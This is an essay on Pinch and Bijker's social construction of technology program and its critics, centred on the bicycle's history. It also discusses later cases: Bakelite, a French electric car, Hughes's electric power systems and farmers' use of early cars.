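# The social construction of technology: Pinch and Bijker's program and its critics

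## Technological determinism and the method Pinch and Bijker proposed

The social construction of technology (SCOT) is a program in sociology for explaining why technologies have the form they have. Most bicycles today, for example, have two low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel and air-filled tyres. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker thought that explaining this design by saying it works best, and that engineers were therefore bound to reach it, leaves out most of what needs explaining. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) proposed starting from the people involved with a machine and asking what it meant to them, what problems they had with it, and how one design prevailed over its rivals. Pinch had been studying disputes among physicists. Bijker and two colleagues had done six case studies of technological innovations, and the bicycle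 became the paper's main example.

### The two claims of technological determinism

SCOT has since become a standard argument against technological determinism. The term covers two claims, and an author can hold one without the other. The first is that technology develops by its own logic, with each advance preparing the next. The second is that technology determines how society changes. Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill brings feudal lords and the steam-mill brings industrial capitalists is usually cited for the second claim, but it raises the question of why the steam-mill appeared when it did.

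The economist Robert Heilbroner saw that these were separate questions and defended a cautious answer to each. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), he argued that production technology follows a fixed order, so a society could not reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. As evidence, he noted that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that most advances look incremental (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can roughly predict what technology will be able to do decades ahead. He admitted that this evidence fell well short of proof.

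His better argument is that technologies have prerequisites. Building a useful steam engine takes some knowledge of how steam behaves and the ability to cast large iron cylinders accurately. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit. Hero of Alexandria had made a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a steam engine industry requires many other trades to adapt their products to it, which takes specialized firms and a large stock of capital. This seems right, but prerequisites only explain why something couldn't be built earlier, such as a reactor in 1700. They don't show that only one design was available once the prerequisites were in place.

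Heilbroner argued that a technology shapes society by requiring a certain kind of workforce and supervision. Late medieval craftsmen could work at home and vary their hours with the season, whereas nineteenth-century mill hands had to be at the factory whenever the machinery was running. He called this position "soft determinism," a phrase he borrowed from William James, and qualified it heavily. He noted that the Soviet Union called itself socialist even though it had much the same technical base as old-fashioned capitalism, and that Japan had women office workers but hardly any typewriters, although engineers credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices. He also conceded that societies steer invention through the rewards they offer. He ended by treating determinism as a problem of one historical period, in which technical change had been let loose while the means of controlling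 it were still rudimentary. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, reprinted the essay as a classic that had renewed the debate among historians of technology.

SCOT is a method for studying how a made thing, or artefact, gets its design, so it bears on the claim that technology develops by its own logic. If several designs were workable and the outcome depended on which people cared about which problems, then internal logic did not determine the design. But Heilbroner's sequence covers whole ages of production, and he could accept that the design of the bicycle was wide open without giving up his claim that the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill. A SCOT study of one artefact is evidence against the view that its particular design was inevitable, but much weaker evidence against the more limited view that accurate metalworking had to come before steam power.

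SCOT bears only indirectly on the claim that technology shapes society. Even if an engine's design came entirely from bargaining among manufacturers, engineers and customers, the engine could still keep every worker to its timetable once it was installed. But SCOT can cast doubt on where that effect comes from. If a design reflects the preferences of particular people, then part of what looks like the machine's influence is really theirs. Heilbroner had allowed for this. He wrote that because designers must consider how educated and how expensive workers are, "the machine will reflect, as much as mould, the social relationships of work."

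### What the 1984 paper was arguing against

Pinch and Bijker's complaints were mostly about how other scholars studied technology. They did not present their paper as an attack on determinism, and the word does not occur in its main text. They come closest to such an attack when they say that William Lazonick's study of the self-acting mule, a spinning machine, explains parts of its development by relations of production rather than "any inner logic of technological development."

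Pinch and Bijker criticized the linear models that economists used to describe innovation. These models ran in stages, six in one version, from basic research through applied research and development towards production. The economists looked at the size of research budgets or the strength of a firm's marketing but said almost nothing about the technology itself. Pinch and Bijker compared this with an older sociology of science that paid so little attention to scientific ideas that the scientists "might as well have produced meat pies." Historians of technology did examine the technology, but they wrote mostly about successes. By one count that Pinch and Bijker cite, 25 volumes of the field's journal *Technology and Culture* contained only nine articles on failed innovations. Pinch and Bijker argued that "the success of an artefact is precisely what needs to be explained," whereas a historian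 who studies only successes can easily assume that an artefact caught on because it was good and look no further.

The paper does bear on determinism here, because anyone who presents the history of a technology as a single line, leaving out the failures, assumes what a determinist would have to prove.

They also complained that scholars studied science and technology separately. Attempts to measure how much technology owes to science had produced conflicting results. Project Hindsight, which the US Defense Department paid for, found that most technological growth came from engineering and mission-oriented projects. Project TRACES, which the National Science Foundation funded in response, found that most of it came from basic research. Pinch and Bijker thought the question was a bad one because it assumed that science and technology are two well-defined things with a measurable flow between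 them. In their view, people negotiate the boundary case by case. If so, a method that had worked on science might also work on technology. *The social construction of facts and artifacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1987) restated the argument as a chapter of *The Social Construction of Technological Systems*, the volume that did most to spread the program.

### Symmetry, and a dispute about the Sun

The method Pinch and Bijker wanted to borrow starts from the rule of symmetry, which David Bloor had laid down for the sociology of knowledge. Bloor asked sociologists to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. For example, X-rays exist and N-rays, which some physicists reported in the early 1900s, do not. But a sociologist who follows Bloor may not say that physicists believed in X-rays because the evidence was good and in N-rays because they were carried away. Applied to technology,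 the rule forbids saying that one bicycle won because it worked and another lost because of fashion or prejudice.

This rule restricts what a sociologist may cite as a cause, but it doesn't deny that X-rays exist. Pinch and Bijker read it more strongly than its wording requires. They say that explanations for why people accept or reject a claim should be sought in the social world "rather than in the Natural World." But a sociologist could treat true and false beliefs alike and still count nature among the causes of both. Similarly, a sociologist could explain successful and failed technologies even-handedly while allowing that some bicycle designs really were faster or less likely to throw the rider.

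Sociologists of science had turned symmetry into a research procedure, the Empirical Programme of Relativism, associated mainly with Harry Collins. Its practitioners study scientific controversies while they are still going on, because once scientists agree, the losing view soon looks silly, and a historian working from published papers struggles to work out why anyone held it. During the dispute, a sociologist can interview both sides. Collins called the scientists most closely involved the "core-set", and the same people can then show how the disagreement ended.

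Pinch's own example was a dispute about whether the Sun oscillates. In 1975 Henry Hill, a physicist at the University of Arizona, made measurements that seemed to show the Sun oscillating at several frequencies. Other groups looked for the oscillations with different techniques, and by 1978 six of them had reported finding nothing at those frequencies. But comparing measurements made with different techniques requires assumptions about physical processes in the photosphere, the Sun's visible surface layer, and Hill disputed those assumptions. He accepted that all the measurements were correct, concluded that the theory connecting them was wrong, and worked out new assumptions under which the other techniques would not detect his oscillations. One critic answered that under "very straightforward assumptions" a big oscillation should have appeared in the critics' data, and it hadn't.

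Pinch and Bijker took this to show that nature had not determined the outcome. Collins had reported a similar case. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected large amounts of gravitational radiation, and several groups failed to confirm the claim, but the physicists could not agree on what would count as repeating his experiment.

The solar case shows that a capable scientist could keep the claim consistent with six negative results. It does not show that Hill's assumptions were as reasonable as his critics', and when Pinch and Bijker wrote, solar physicists seemed to be concluding that the oscillations Hill had claimed did not exist. Pinch and Bijker say that the example is "merely illustrative" and that a convincing case would have to go through all the technical arguments. Without that work, a reader can accept that the results left some room for argument but suspect that it was small.

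### The procedure

The Empirical Programme of Relativism has three stages, and Pinch and Bijker transfer each of them to technology.

The analyst begins by showing interpretive flexibility. In science, this means that a finding is open to more than one reading. For an artefact, it means that different people attach different meanings to it and therefore design it differently. The claim about design matters most. The sociologist Michael Mulkay had pointed out that it is easy to show that television means different things in different settings, but much harder to show that what counts as a working television set also varies. Pinch and Bijker accepted this challenge and argued that different meanings lead people to different problems and solutions, and so to physically different machines.

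To find those meanings the analyst looks for relevant social groups. A relevant social group is a set of people or organizations who share one set of meanings for the artefact. Pinch and Bijker give two questions for finding one:

1. Does the artefact mean anything at all to these people? Users obviously qualify, but so do opponents, such as the villagers who threw stones at cyclists.
2. Do they all give it the same meaning? If not, it may be better to split the group. Pinch and Bijker separate women cyclists from other cyclists, but they did not expect women to form a separate group of users of fluorescent lamps.

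The analyst then describes each group in detail, because labels like "consumers" explain very little, and lists the problems its members have with the artefact. On this view, something is a problem only if it is a problem for some group. For each problem, the analyst sets out the solutions people tried or proposed. These need not be technical, since a court ruling or a change in moral attitudes can also remove a problem. The result is a branching picture in which many variants compete and a few survive. Both questions leave much to the analyst's judgement, and any group the analyst overlooks will be missing from the explanation.

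The range of designs then narrows through stabilization and closure. Stabilization is the gradual process by which people come to take one form of an artefact for granted, and it may go faster in one group than in another. Pinch and Bijker suggest the number of definitions and specifications people need when they talk about an artefact as a rough measure, since they need fewer as it stabilizes. They add that the measure is imperfect because a patent will include more detail than a handbook, however stable the artefact is. Closure is the end of a controversy, which happens when the relevant groups see the problem as solved, whether or not an engineer would agree.

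Pinch and Bijker describe two ways of reaching closure. In rhetorical closure, an argument or a result ends the debate for the wider community without convincing the specialists. Their example again involves Hill, whose result prevailed this time. In 1967 the Princeton physicist Robert Dicke reported that the Sun was slightly flattened, which threatened one of the main successes of Einstein's general theory of relativity. By 1974, eighteen theoretical papers had challenged the result. Then Hill made a new measurement that contradicted Dicke's, and from then on people cited it whenever the question came up, without exploring its possible loopholes. Advertising can end debate about a technology in a similar way. In closure by redefinition of the problem, a group that had no use for an artefact accepts it as the solution to a different problem the group has, as racing cyclists did with the air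 tyre.

The last stage is to relate all this to the wider social and political context. Pinch and Bijker reasoned that a group's circumstances shape its norms and values, which shape the meaning it gives to an artefact, which in turn shapes the design. But nobody had yet carried out this stage in a study of contemporary science, and for technology they could say only that relevant social groups seemed "to suggest a way forward." Until someone fills this considerable gap, a SCOT study can report that young sportsmen wanted speed, older men wanted safety, and these wishes led to different bicycles, but it does not explain why the groups wanted what they did or why one group's wishes counted for more.

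Pinch and Bijker acknowledged that SCOT was "only in its early empirical stages" and that they had examined just two kinds of closure. They called the function of their model "primarily heuristic," meaning that it serves mainly to bring out what is relevant in a case, although they also had explanatory aims for it. A heuristic can't refute determinism, because it only leads researchers to look for rival designs and for groups who disagreed about them. Whether there were any, and whether they affected the outcome, depends on the history of the particular artefact.

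## The bicycle: how the high-wheeler gave way to the safety bicycle

People usually tell the history of the bicycle as a line of improvements and hardly mention other designs. The boneshaker of the 1860s had pedals fixed to its front wheel. The high-wheeler kept the fixed pedals but had a much bigger front wheel. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 had a lower front wheel and a chain that drove the rear one. In this account, the safety bicycle that was standard by 1898 seems only a short step from the Bicyclette.

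Pinch and Bijker thought this linear path was visible only in hindsight. The Bicyclette, supposedly the key step, failed commercially, while manufacturers were selling some of the "safety ordinaries," high-wheelers modified to be less dangerous. Safety ordinaries included the Xtraordinary (1878), the Facile (1879) and the Club Safety (1885). In the linear history they are "amusing aberrations," but cyclists at the time saw them as serious rivals. So Pinch and Bijker drew a "multi-directional" diagram, with variants branching off the high-wheeler, and asked why some survived and others died.

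Pinch and Bijker had good reason to distrust histories that present the bicycle's development as a straight line of progress. According to *Bicycle Histories, they have a past, but do they have a future?* (2016), a review essay on popular histories of cycling, cyclists wrote the first of these histories, partly to prove that the newest machine was better than everything before it. Later writers mostly copied them.

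But competition among several designs doesn't mean that any of the others could have won. The linear account is also partly true. In *Bicycle*, the historian Herlihy argues that high-wheel production laid "the technical and social foundation" for the safety bicycle. This resembles Heilbroner's point about prerequisites, and it is compatible with any number of competing designs. To find out whether another design could have won, one has to look at why the others failed.

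### Who rode, and who objected

Pinch and Bijker start with the high-wheeler's riders, "young men of means and nerve," including clerks, schoolmasters and dons, who rode more for sport than for transport. The *Daily Telegraph* called bicycling a "healthy and manly pursuit." These men did not much object to the danger, which may have been part of the appeal.

Older men worried about falling off the high-wheeler. Women were not supposed to ride it, though they could ride tricycles. In 1885 a magazine advice column told a young lady that riding a bicycle was "not in itself sinful" and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. People also argued about whether a woman on a high-wheeler should wear skirts or trousers.

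Pinch and Bijker also count anti-cyclists as a relevant social group. The Rev. L. Meadows White complained that people pushed sticks into his wheels and threw caps into the machinery, especially when he rode through a village just after school closed, so some of these opponents were presumably children. Pinch and Bijker do not trace any feature of the bicycle to the anti-cyclists, so a group can apparently qualify as relevant without affecting the design.

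Women affected the design, although the evidence comes late. In 1890 a reviewer at the Stanley Exhibition, an annual cycle show, remarked on the number of safety bicycles adapted for ladies. This is good evidence that makers altered the safety bicycle to suit women. But manufacturers had already been selling rear-driven safeties for several years, so it is weak evidence that women's needs had brought the safety bicycle about.

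### The macho machine and the unsafe machine

Pinch and Bijker's central claim about the high-wheeler is that these groups were, in effect, dealing with two different machines. Sporting young men saw a fast, virile bicycle, which Pinch and Bijker call the "macho machine," and wanted to improve it by enlarging the front wheel. One of the last of its line was the Rudge Ordinary of 1892, with a 56-inch wheel and air tyres. To women and elderly men, the same bicycle was the "unsafe machine." The rider sat almost directly above the centre of the big wheel, so hitting a brick usually threw him over the handlebar. Efforts to make the bicycle safer by lowering the front wheel, moving the saddle back and sloping the front fork led to the Xtraordinary and the Bicyclette.

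Pinch and Bijker used the bicycle to answer Mulkay's challenge about the working television set. A high-wheeler worked for a racing man but not for his father, and the two men's complaints pushed designers in opposite directions.

I think the answer succeeds in a limited sense, because it shows that groups applied different standards and that these standards mattered for the design. But people who choose a standard can't choose whether a bicycle meets it. Hitting a brick would throw a young man over the handlebar as readily as an old one. The witness Pinch and Bijker quote on the danger had been an enthusiastic rider of the high-wheeler himself, and was neither a woman nor elderly when he rode. He said that only fairly young and athletic men could manage it. He agreed with the people who stayed off it about what the machine did, but disagreed with them about whether the risk was worth taking.

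The claim that social groups shaped the bicycle's design also needs more support. Makers did lower the wheel and move the saddle back, but to show that they did so for women and elderly men, one would want evidence of whom Lawson and the others hoped to sell to.

### What the size of the wheel decided

There is a simple physical reason why sporting cyclists wanted big wheels. When the pedals are fixed to the wheel, one turn of the pedals moves the bicycle forward by one circumference, which is π times the diameter. Assume a rider who turns the pedals 80 times a minute:

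| Drive | Driving wheel | Distance per pedal turn | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 56 inches | 4.47 m | 21 km/h |
| Direct | 42 inches | 3.35 m | 16 km/h |
| Chain, geared 2 to 1 | 28 inches | 4.47 m | 21 km/h |

Reducing the diameter of a directly driven wheel from 56 to 42 inches therefore cuts the speed by a quarter, unless the rider pedals faster. A larger wheel increases the speed, but the length of the rider's legs soon limits its size because he has to reach the pedals at the hub. To reach 25 km/h at the same pedalling rate, he would need a wheel of about 65 inches.

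With direct drive, anyone who wanted more speed had to sit higher, so the conflict between the young men and everyone else came from the design itself. A chain removes this conflict. If it turns the wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, a 28-inch wheel goes as far per pedal turn as a directly driven 56-inch one, and the rider sits much nearer the ground. A determinist can fairly say that this explains most of what happened, because once a low, geared bicycle could match the high-wheeler's speed, the high-wheeler had little left to attract riders except its danger.

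This leaves some room for social explanation, though less than Pinch and Bijker suggest. The arithmetic doesn't explain why riders cared enough about speed to accept the danger, or why makers would gear one wheel rather than the other. Ritchie's thesis on early cycling, *Bicycle Racing and Recreation*, describes "geared-up ordinaries," sold between about 1882 and 1890, which kept front-wheel drive but used gearing to allow a smaller front wheel. There were also engineering reasons to prefer the rear-driven safety, which was more stable and could not pitch forwards. Still, makers produced both designs from the mid-1880s until about 1890.

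The Bicyclette had a chain in 1879 but still failed, which is the hardest fact for the determinist to explain. The main text of the 1984 paper gives no reason for the failure. If chains were still too weak or too heavy, the failure was technical and consistent with determinism. If it failed because young men would not be seen on what Pinch and Bijker call a "rather ugly crocodile-like bicycle," then one group's taste held back a workable design for years.

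### The Facile advertisement

Pinch and Bijker use the bicycle to illustrate both their kinds of closure. In their example of rhetorical closure, advertisers for the Facile asked cyclists why they would risk their lives on "high Machines" when a 40- or 42-inch Facile offered all the same advantages "together with almost absolute safety." Engineers knew that a bicycle of that height, with the rider so far forward, was still dangerous.

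The advertisement is a weak example. Pinch and Bijker present it as an attempt to close the safety controversy around the high-wheeler by declaring that machine safe, but it promotes a lower machine by describing high ones as dangerous. Its boast about "all the advantages" is more doubtful. As the table shows, a rider on an ungeared 42-inch wheel would have had to pedal a third faster to keep up with a friend on a 56-inch machine.

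There is also no evidence that the Facile advertisement worked. Pinch and Bijker say only that "an attempt was made." Makers kept looking for safer bicycles, which they would hardly have done if customers had believed the problem was solved. To show rhetorical closure, we would need to find a group that stopped worrying about safety because of what it had read, and the Facile case has no such group.

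### The air tyre

The evidence for closure by redefinition of the problem is much better. According to the Online Bicycle Museum's *The Pneumatic Tyre*, Dunlop fitted inflated tubes of canvas and rubber to his son's tricycle and patented the idea in 1888. He meant it as a cure for vibration, which was a nuisance on small wheels. Nearly every exhibitor of rear-driven safeties at one cycle show, according to a report, had some device to reduce it, mostly springs in the frame, saddle or steering-bar.

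At first hardly anyone wanted Dunlop's air tyre, which was meant to reduce vibration. Messenger boys laughed at the "sausage tyre." Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not think vibration was a problem. Most engineers thought the tyre was a monstrosity. A reviewer at the Stanley Exhibition, who had not tried it, expected it to be hard to keep inflated and noted reports that it slipped on muddy roads. He thought its looks alone would keep it out of general use.

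Then people raced on it. On 18 May 1889 Willie Hume, captain of a Belfast cycling club, won all four of his events at a sports meeting there on air tyres, and he went on to win all but one of the cycling events at a meeting in Liverpool. A summary of the British amateur championships from 1896, which Ritchie reprints, shows how quickly the rest followed:

- In 1889 the National Cyclists' Union held its first championships for safety bicycles.
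- In 1890 R.J. Mecredy won every one of them on air tyres. The high-wheelers still had their own championships, and F.J. Osmond won all of those.
- In 1892 hardly anyone entered the high-wheeler races.
- In 1893 the Union abandoned them.

Pinch and Bijker add that handicappers soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable start over low bicycles with air tyres. That comparison does not separate the effect of the tyre from that of the rest of the bicycle. Mecredy's wins are better evidence because he was racing against other safeties, although a very good rider could have won every race without the tyre's help. The best evidence for the tyre is that before long no serious racer would compete on anything else.

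Pinch and Bijker argue that the tyre's meaning had changed. Sporting cyclists accepted it as a solution to the problem of how to go as fast as possible, but never came to see it as a cure for vibration.

A sceptic could say, without any sociology, that people bought the tyre because they found out it was faster. Pinch and Bijker anticipated this objection and replied that there was nothing "natural" about the outcome. Cyclists could have decided that speed was not the most important thing about a bicycle, or that a race track was a poor test of speed on ordinary roads.

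I find this half convincing. Racing was a chosen test, and a different test might have favoured something else. Otto Beaujon, in a paper for the International Cycling History Conference's *Cycle History 10*, asked whether organized racing had stunted the bicycle's development. But the racers had chosen their test long before Dunlop came along. They had always wanted to go fast, and in 1889 they learned that a tyre they had laughed at would help, so they did not redefine anything. And nobody could have negotiated the result once the race had started. The two meanings are also closer than they look. On a rough surface a hard tyre wastes some of the rider's effort in bouncing him up and down. A soft tyre wastes less, so it was probably fast for much the same reason that it was comfortable.

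Pinch and Bijker say that speed also won over the general public, but their evidence is all about racers, and it isn't obvious why someone who cycled to church should care who won at Belfast. Ritchie suggests that wins on the track gave the public a reason to buy, because the bicycle industry used racing to advertise its products as well as to test them. If that is what happened, it is a properly social explanation, and a better one than a change of meaning.

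Pinch and Bijker explain how the air tyre won over the two groups who knew least about tyres, but not how the engineers came to accept it, which they write "is another story, and need not be told here." This is a pity, because that story would best separate the two readings. The engineers had specific technical objections about slipping and keeping the air in. Perhaps trials and better tyres answered those objections, in which case "it worked" is most of the explanation. Or perhaps the engineers still had doubts and gave in because customers were demanding air tyres.

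### Nineteen years

Pinch and Bijker treat the invention of the safety bicycle as a process of stabilization that lasted from 1879 to 1898, whereas histories that look for a single moment of invention tend to date it to 1884. At the start of this process, people saw a jumble of bicycles and tricycles, including the Bicyclette. By the end, nobody needed to explain that a "safety bicycle" was a low-wheeled machine with a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres.

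This is one of the more persuasive parts of the paper. Nobody could have invented that bicycle in 1884, because Dunlop did not patent his air tyre until 1888. The dates also support the claim that stabilization can run at different speeds in different groups. Racers had given up the high-wheeler by 1893, while in 1896 manufacturers were still selling spring frames to deal with the vibration that air tyres had supposedly cured. The starting date of 1879 is more questionable, because it relies on the kind of hindsight Pinch and Bijker criticized. It is the date of Lawson's machine, a commercial failure singled out only because later bicycles resembled it.

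Cox (2018), in *Rethinking Bicycle Histories*, complains that popular writers took "stabilization" to mean that the bicycle's history was over once the safety had arrived. Book-length histories still concentrate on the nineteenth century and cover the twentieth in much less detail, even though people went on designing new kinds of bicycle, including mountain bikes. Cox also thinks that SCOT, which was supposed to bring users into the story, ended up drawing attention to the machine and away from its riders and the roads they rode on. He accepts that Pinch and Bijker intended none of this. They wrote of "growing and diminishing degrees of stabilization," which allows a settled design to become unsettled again.

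### Clayton's charge

A more basic complaint is that the history is wrong. Nick Clayton edited *The Boneshaker*, the journal of a club for old bicycles, and had started the International Cycling History Conference in 1990. At its 1999 meeting in Nijmegen, he accused Bijker of many serious inaccuracies in a paper called "Of Bicycles, Bijker, and Bunkum." The proceedings' editors called the paper "devastatingly detailed" and said they looked forward to Bijker's response. Clayton had founded their conference, so they were not neutral, but they knew a lot about bicycles. Clayton pursued the charge in an exchange with Bijker and Pinch in 2002.

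Pinch and Bijker's diagram of the linear history includes bicycles by Guilmet and Macmillan. The 2016 review essay calls the chain-driven Meyer-Guilmet machine a likely fake. Its supporters date it to 1870, but it only turned up in 1908. The essay finds no convincing evidence for Macmillan's bicycle either. Both machines belong to the version of history that Pinch and Bijker were attacking, so removing them does little to weaken their argument directly. If the Guilmet bicycle were real, however, makers would have known about chain drive throughout the high-wheeler era and passed it over, which would be strong evidence for SCOT. Without it, the chain becomes important only with Lawson in 1879, and the technical explanation looks better.

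Even if Clayton is right that the 1984 history is full of mistakes, some of SCOT's claims about the bicycle would still hold because they don't depend on Pinch and Bijker's account. Ritchie also treats the Facile and the Kangaroo, a rival from the same years, as alternative designs, so there was competition. The race results support the story of the air tyre. The safety bicycle also took years to reach its final form, whichever historian's dates are used.

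The claim most vulnerable to historians' criticism is that different groups produced different bicycles by giving the high-wheeler different meanings. It depends on what particular makers were trying to do and for whom, and this is where the 1984 paper offers the least evidence. If historians disproved the claim, the answer to Mulkay would fail too. SCOT could still be used as a method, since someone could apply it to a better history, but it would have lost its best-known success.

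## The 1987 volume and later cases: Bakelite, electric cars, farm automobiles and mountain bikes

The program soon took up cases other than the bicycle. In 1984, the year Pinch and Bijker published their paper, several historians of technology joined the sociologists at a conference in the Netherlands. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes 1991) reports that they set out the social construction approach there. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, then edited the conference volume, *The Social Construction of Technological Systems*, with Bijker and Pinch. Its cases ranged from Portuguese ships to missile guidance.

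The contributors largely agreed about what was wrong with the older histories, which followed machines from one improvement to the next, but they disagreed about what should replace them. Pinch and Bijker explained an artefact by the groups who cared about it. The French sociologist Michel Callon thought a list of social groups left out half the causes. Hughes studied whole systems in which power stations, banks and laws depend on one another. He later wrote that few people would dispute the argument about the bicycle, but he wondered how many saw technology, as Pinch and Bijker did, "as congealed social interests." The approaches never merged, and twenty years after the volume, Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, was still comparing them as separate models.

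### Bakelite and the technological frame

Bijker's own chapter, *The social construction of bakelite* (1987), dealt with the first fully synthetic plastic. Chemists had known since the 1870s that phenol and formaldehyde react to form a resin, but for over thirty years nobody made a successful plastic from it. Leo Baekeland, a Belgian-born chemist working in New York State, succeeded in 1907 by controlling the reaction with heat and pressure. Other chemists had the same ingredients and good reason to try, since celluloid, the plastic then in use, caught fire easily.

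Bijker introduced the technological frame to explain why they missed it. A frame is the combination of theories, unwritten know-how, design methods, tests, goals and habits of use that structures how a group deals with an artefact. Celluloid chemists made their plastic by softening nitrocellulose with a solvent, camphor, and in Bijker's account they treated the new resin as another solvent problem. Baekeland had worked on photographic paper and electrochemistry before he turned to the resin. A person can belong strongly to one frame and weakly to another, and the case is usually read as showing that Baekeland succeeded because he belonged more to the electrochemical engineers' frame than to the celluloid chemists'.

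The frame addressed a weakness in the 1984 method, which could not easily explain where a group's shared meaning came from or how one member came to see the artefact differently.

But the explanation could easily become circular. An analyst who already knows that Baekeland succeeded can always find some respect in which he stood outside the celluloid frame. Kikuchi (2024), in *The concepts of technological frame revisited and technological frame parts*, re-examined Bijker's case study and concluded that Baekeland had built the frame behind the synthesis from parts of several frames, including the celluloid chemists', rather than using the electrochemical engineers' frame. That may be a better description of how he worked, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any inventor will have borrowed something from an existing frame.

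Bakelite is also mixed evidence about determinism. The ingredients were available for decades before anyone used them successfully, so having the prerequisites was not enough. But the British electrical engineer James Swinburne independently developed a similar resin and lost the race for the patent by a day. Heilbroner had cited near-simultaneous discoveries of this kind as a sign that technology follows an order of its own. Swinburne was another outsider to celluloid, as Bijker could point out, but the timing still suggests that somebody was going to find Bakelite at about that time.

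### An electric car that needed a catalyst

Callon's *Society in the Making* examines an electric car that never found a market. In the early 1970s, engineers at Electricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, proposed the car in technical publications and applications for government funding. Callon noticed that these proposals described a future society in as much detail as the vehicle.

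EDF's engineers expected city people to turn against noise, fumes and the car as a status symbol. Improved lead batteries would power public transport first. Fuel cells would then open up the private market, with cars reaching 90 km/h, provided someone developed a safe catalyst cheaper than platinum. Another company would build the motors and batteries, leaving Renault, which hoped to become Europe's largest car maker again, to build only the chassis and bodies.

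For three years nobody contradicted them. Renault knew little electrochemistry and started working feverishly on electric cars itself, and a sudden rise in oil prices seemed to help EDF's case. Then the cheap catalysts turned out to get contaminated quickly, which made the fuel cells unusable. Renault's engineers attacked the rest of the plan. They said EDF's zinc-air battery was the shaky project of a handful of researchers and would require service stations all over the country to change the used electrolyte. They pointed out that the protests against cars had died down. Within a few months nobody believed in the electric car any more.

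Callon concluded that the explanation should treat the catalysts in the same way as Renault, the ministries and the consumers. He called such a set of linked human and non-human elements an "actor network". Each element keeps its role only as long as the others keep theirs. Once the catalyst failed, EDF could no longer treat the fuel cell as one simple component and had to deal with rival experts, hydrogen chemistry and the price of precious metals.

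This gives Callon an advantage over SCOT. His approach has an obvious place for facts that no group chose, such as what happens when a high-wheeler hits a brick, whereas the bicycle study had trouble with them. His language is less helpful. He writes that the catalysts "refused to play their part", but his argument only requires that they became contaminated, which an ordinary historian could also have said.

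Contamination was fatal to the electric car partly because the plan relied on cheap fuel cells to reach millions of private motorists. Callon's case therefore counts against the idea that technology has its own logic, although chemistry was a large part of why the car failed.

Callon also hoped that sociologists could use such projects to test theories of society. EDF's forecast resembled the views of Alain Touraine, who expected protest movements to lead France into a post-industrial age. Renault's resembled those of Pierre Bourdieu, who thought people would keep using consumer goods to compete for status. Market results seemed to support Bourdieu, but Callon says this was luck, because a cheap catalyst might have proved Touraine right. If so, sociologists could not tell from the car's failure which of EDF's assumptions had been wrong.

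He did warn that the failure might be short-lived. Electric cars have since become a mass-market product, mostly with lithium-ion batteries, so EDF's engineers were right about the motor. But many people buy the cars as status symbols, so what the engineers predicted about society has so far been wrong.

### Electric power and momentum

Hughes compared the electricity supplies of whole cities. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had combined its supply into a single system with a few large power stations, while Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations, 49 types of supply system and 10 frequencies. A Londoner might make toast, light an office and read at home with different kinds of electricity.

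Hughes attributed this to the laws on electricity supply that Parliament had been passing since 1882. These laws protected local governments, which could not regulate or buy up a system that spread beyond their borders. The engineers complained that most of the borders were "of medieval ecclesiastical origin". Hughes found no technical reason for the difference. British physics was excellent, the universities taught electrical engineering well, and London's stations were small but well designed.

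This is a better test of determinism than the bicycle, because London and Chicago had access to much the same equipment and built very different systems. But London's electricity was expensive and its people used little of it, partly for a technical reason. *Momentum*, an essay on the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's website, explains that power companies become more efficient by serving a wide area in which demand varies through the day. Suppose an office district needs 10 megawatts by day and 4 in the evening, and a residential district needs the reverse. One company serving both districts needs 14 megawatts of plant, but two separate companies need 20 between them, so Parliament could keep the companies separate only if someone paid for the extra 6.

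Another of Hughes's ideas comes closer to determinism. He borrowed the military term "reverse salient" for a part of a system that falls behind as the rest advances. When shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, they disturbed the magnetic compass. Longer-range guns then made compass errors more serious. By the eve of the First World War, Elmer Sperry and other inventors had introduced the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not affect. Arms-race spending funded the work, so it had a social cause. Still, one set of technical advances had created the problem that the next solved, which is much what Heilbroner meant by a sequence.

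Hughes's best-known concept is technological momentum. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, he used the phrase for the way successful systems become harder to change and can eventually seem to drive themselves. People invest money in factories and years in careers, and equipment accumulates around the system. Large companies also buy up their suppliers and try to control the unions, which leaves fewer outsiders able to interfere.

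Hughes concedes quite a lot to the claim that technology shapes society. Somebody who moves into a house with a mains supply has to buy appliances that suit it, whoever chose the voltage. He concedes much less to the claim that technology develops by its own logic, because a system becomes entrenched through what people have invested in it. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (Understanding Society, 2020) summarizes his position as the view that a system's course depends on social pressures as well as on what the science and the materials allow. Heilbroner had treated determinism as the problem of one period in history, and Hughes in effect moved it to one period in the life of each system, after the most important choices have been made.

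Even then, a system can lose momentum. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting extend Hughes's sequence to include later stages, in which people rebuild a mature system, fight over it or let it decline.

### Farm cars as engines

American farmers showed that users can also do something new with a settled technology without waiting for its makers. Kline and Pinch (1996) chose the car for *Users as Agents of Technological Change* because its basic layout, a front engine driving the rear wheels, was standard by 1909. They used farm journals, the Ford company's archives and oral histories, including interviews with 23 farm families in New York State.

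Many farmers hated the car at first because it frightened horses and killed chickens. They called it the "devil wagon". In 1909 farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped thirteen cars. The opposition faded once manufacturers sold cheaper cars suited to country roads, above all Ford's Model T, which came out in late 1908. By 1920 farm households were more likely than other households to own a car (30 percent versus 24 percent).

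Farmers also used these cars for farm and household work. As early as 1903, the Kansas farmer George Schmidt advised readers of the *Rural New Yorker* to block up the rear axle and run a belt from one wheel to a corn sheller, saw or pump. Others used their cars to power washing machines or pull hay rakes. Seven of the 23 New York families remembered that they or their neighbours had used a car as a power source, rake or pickup truck. The original SCOT model, which concentrated on the design stage, did not account for this return of interpretive flexibility after the design had stabilized.

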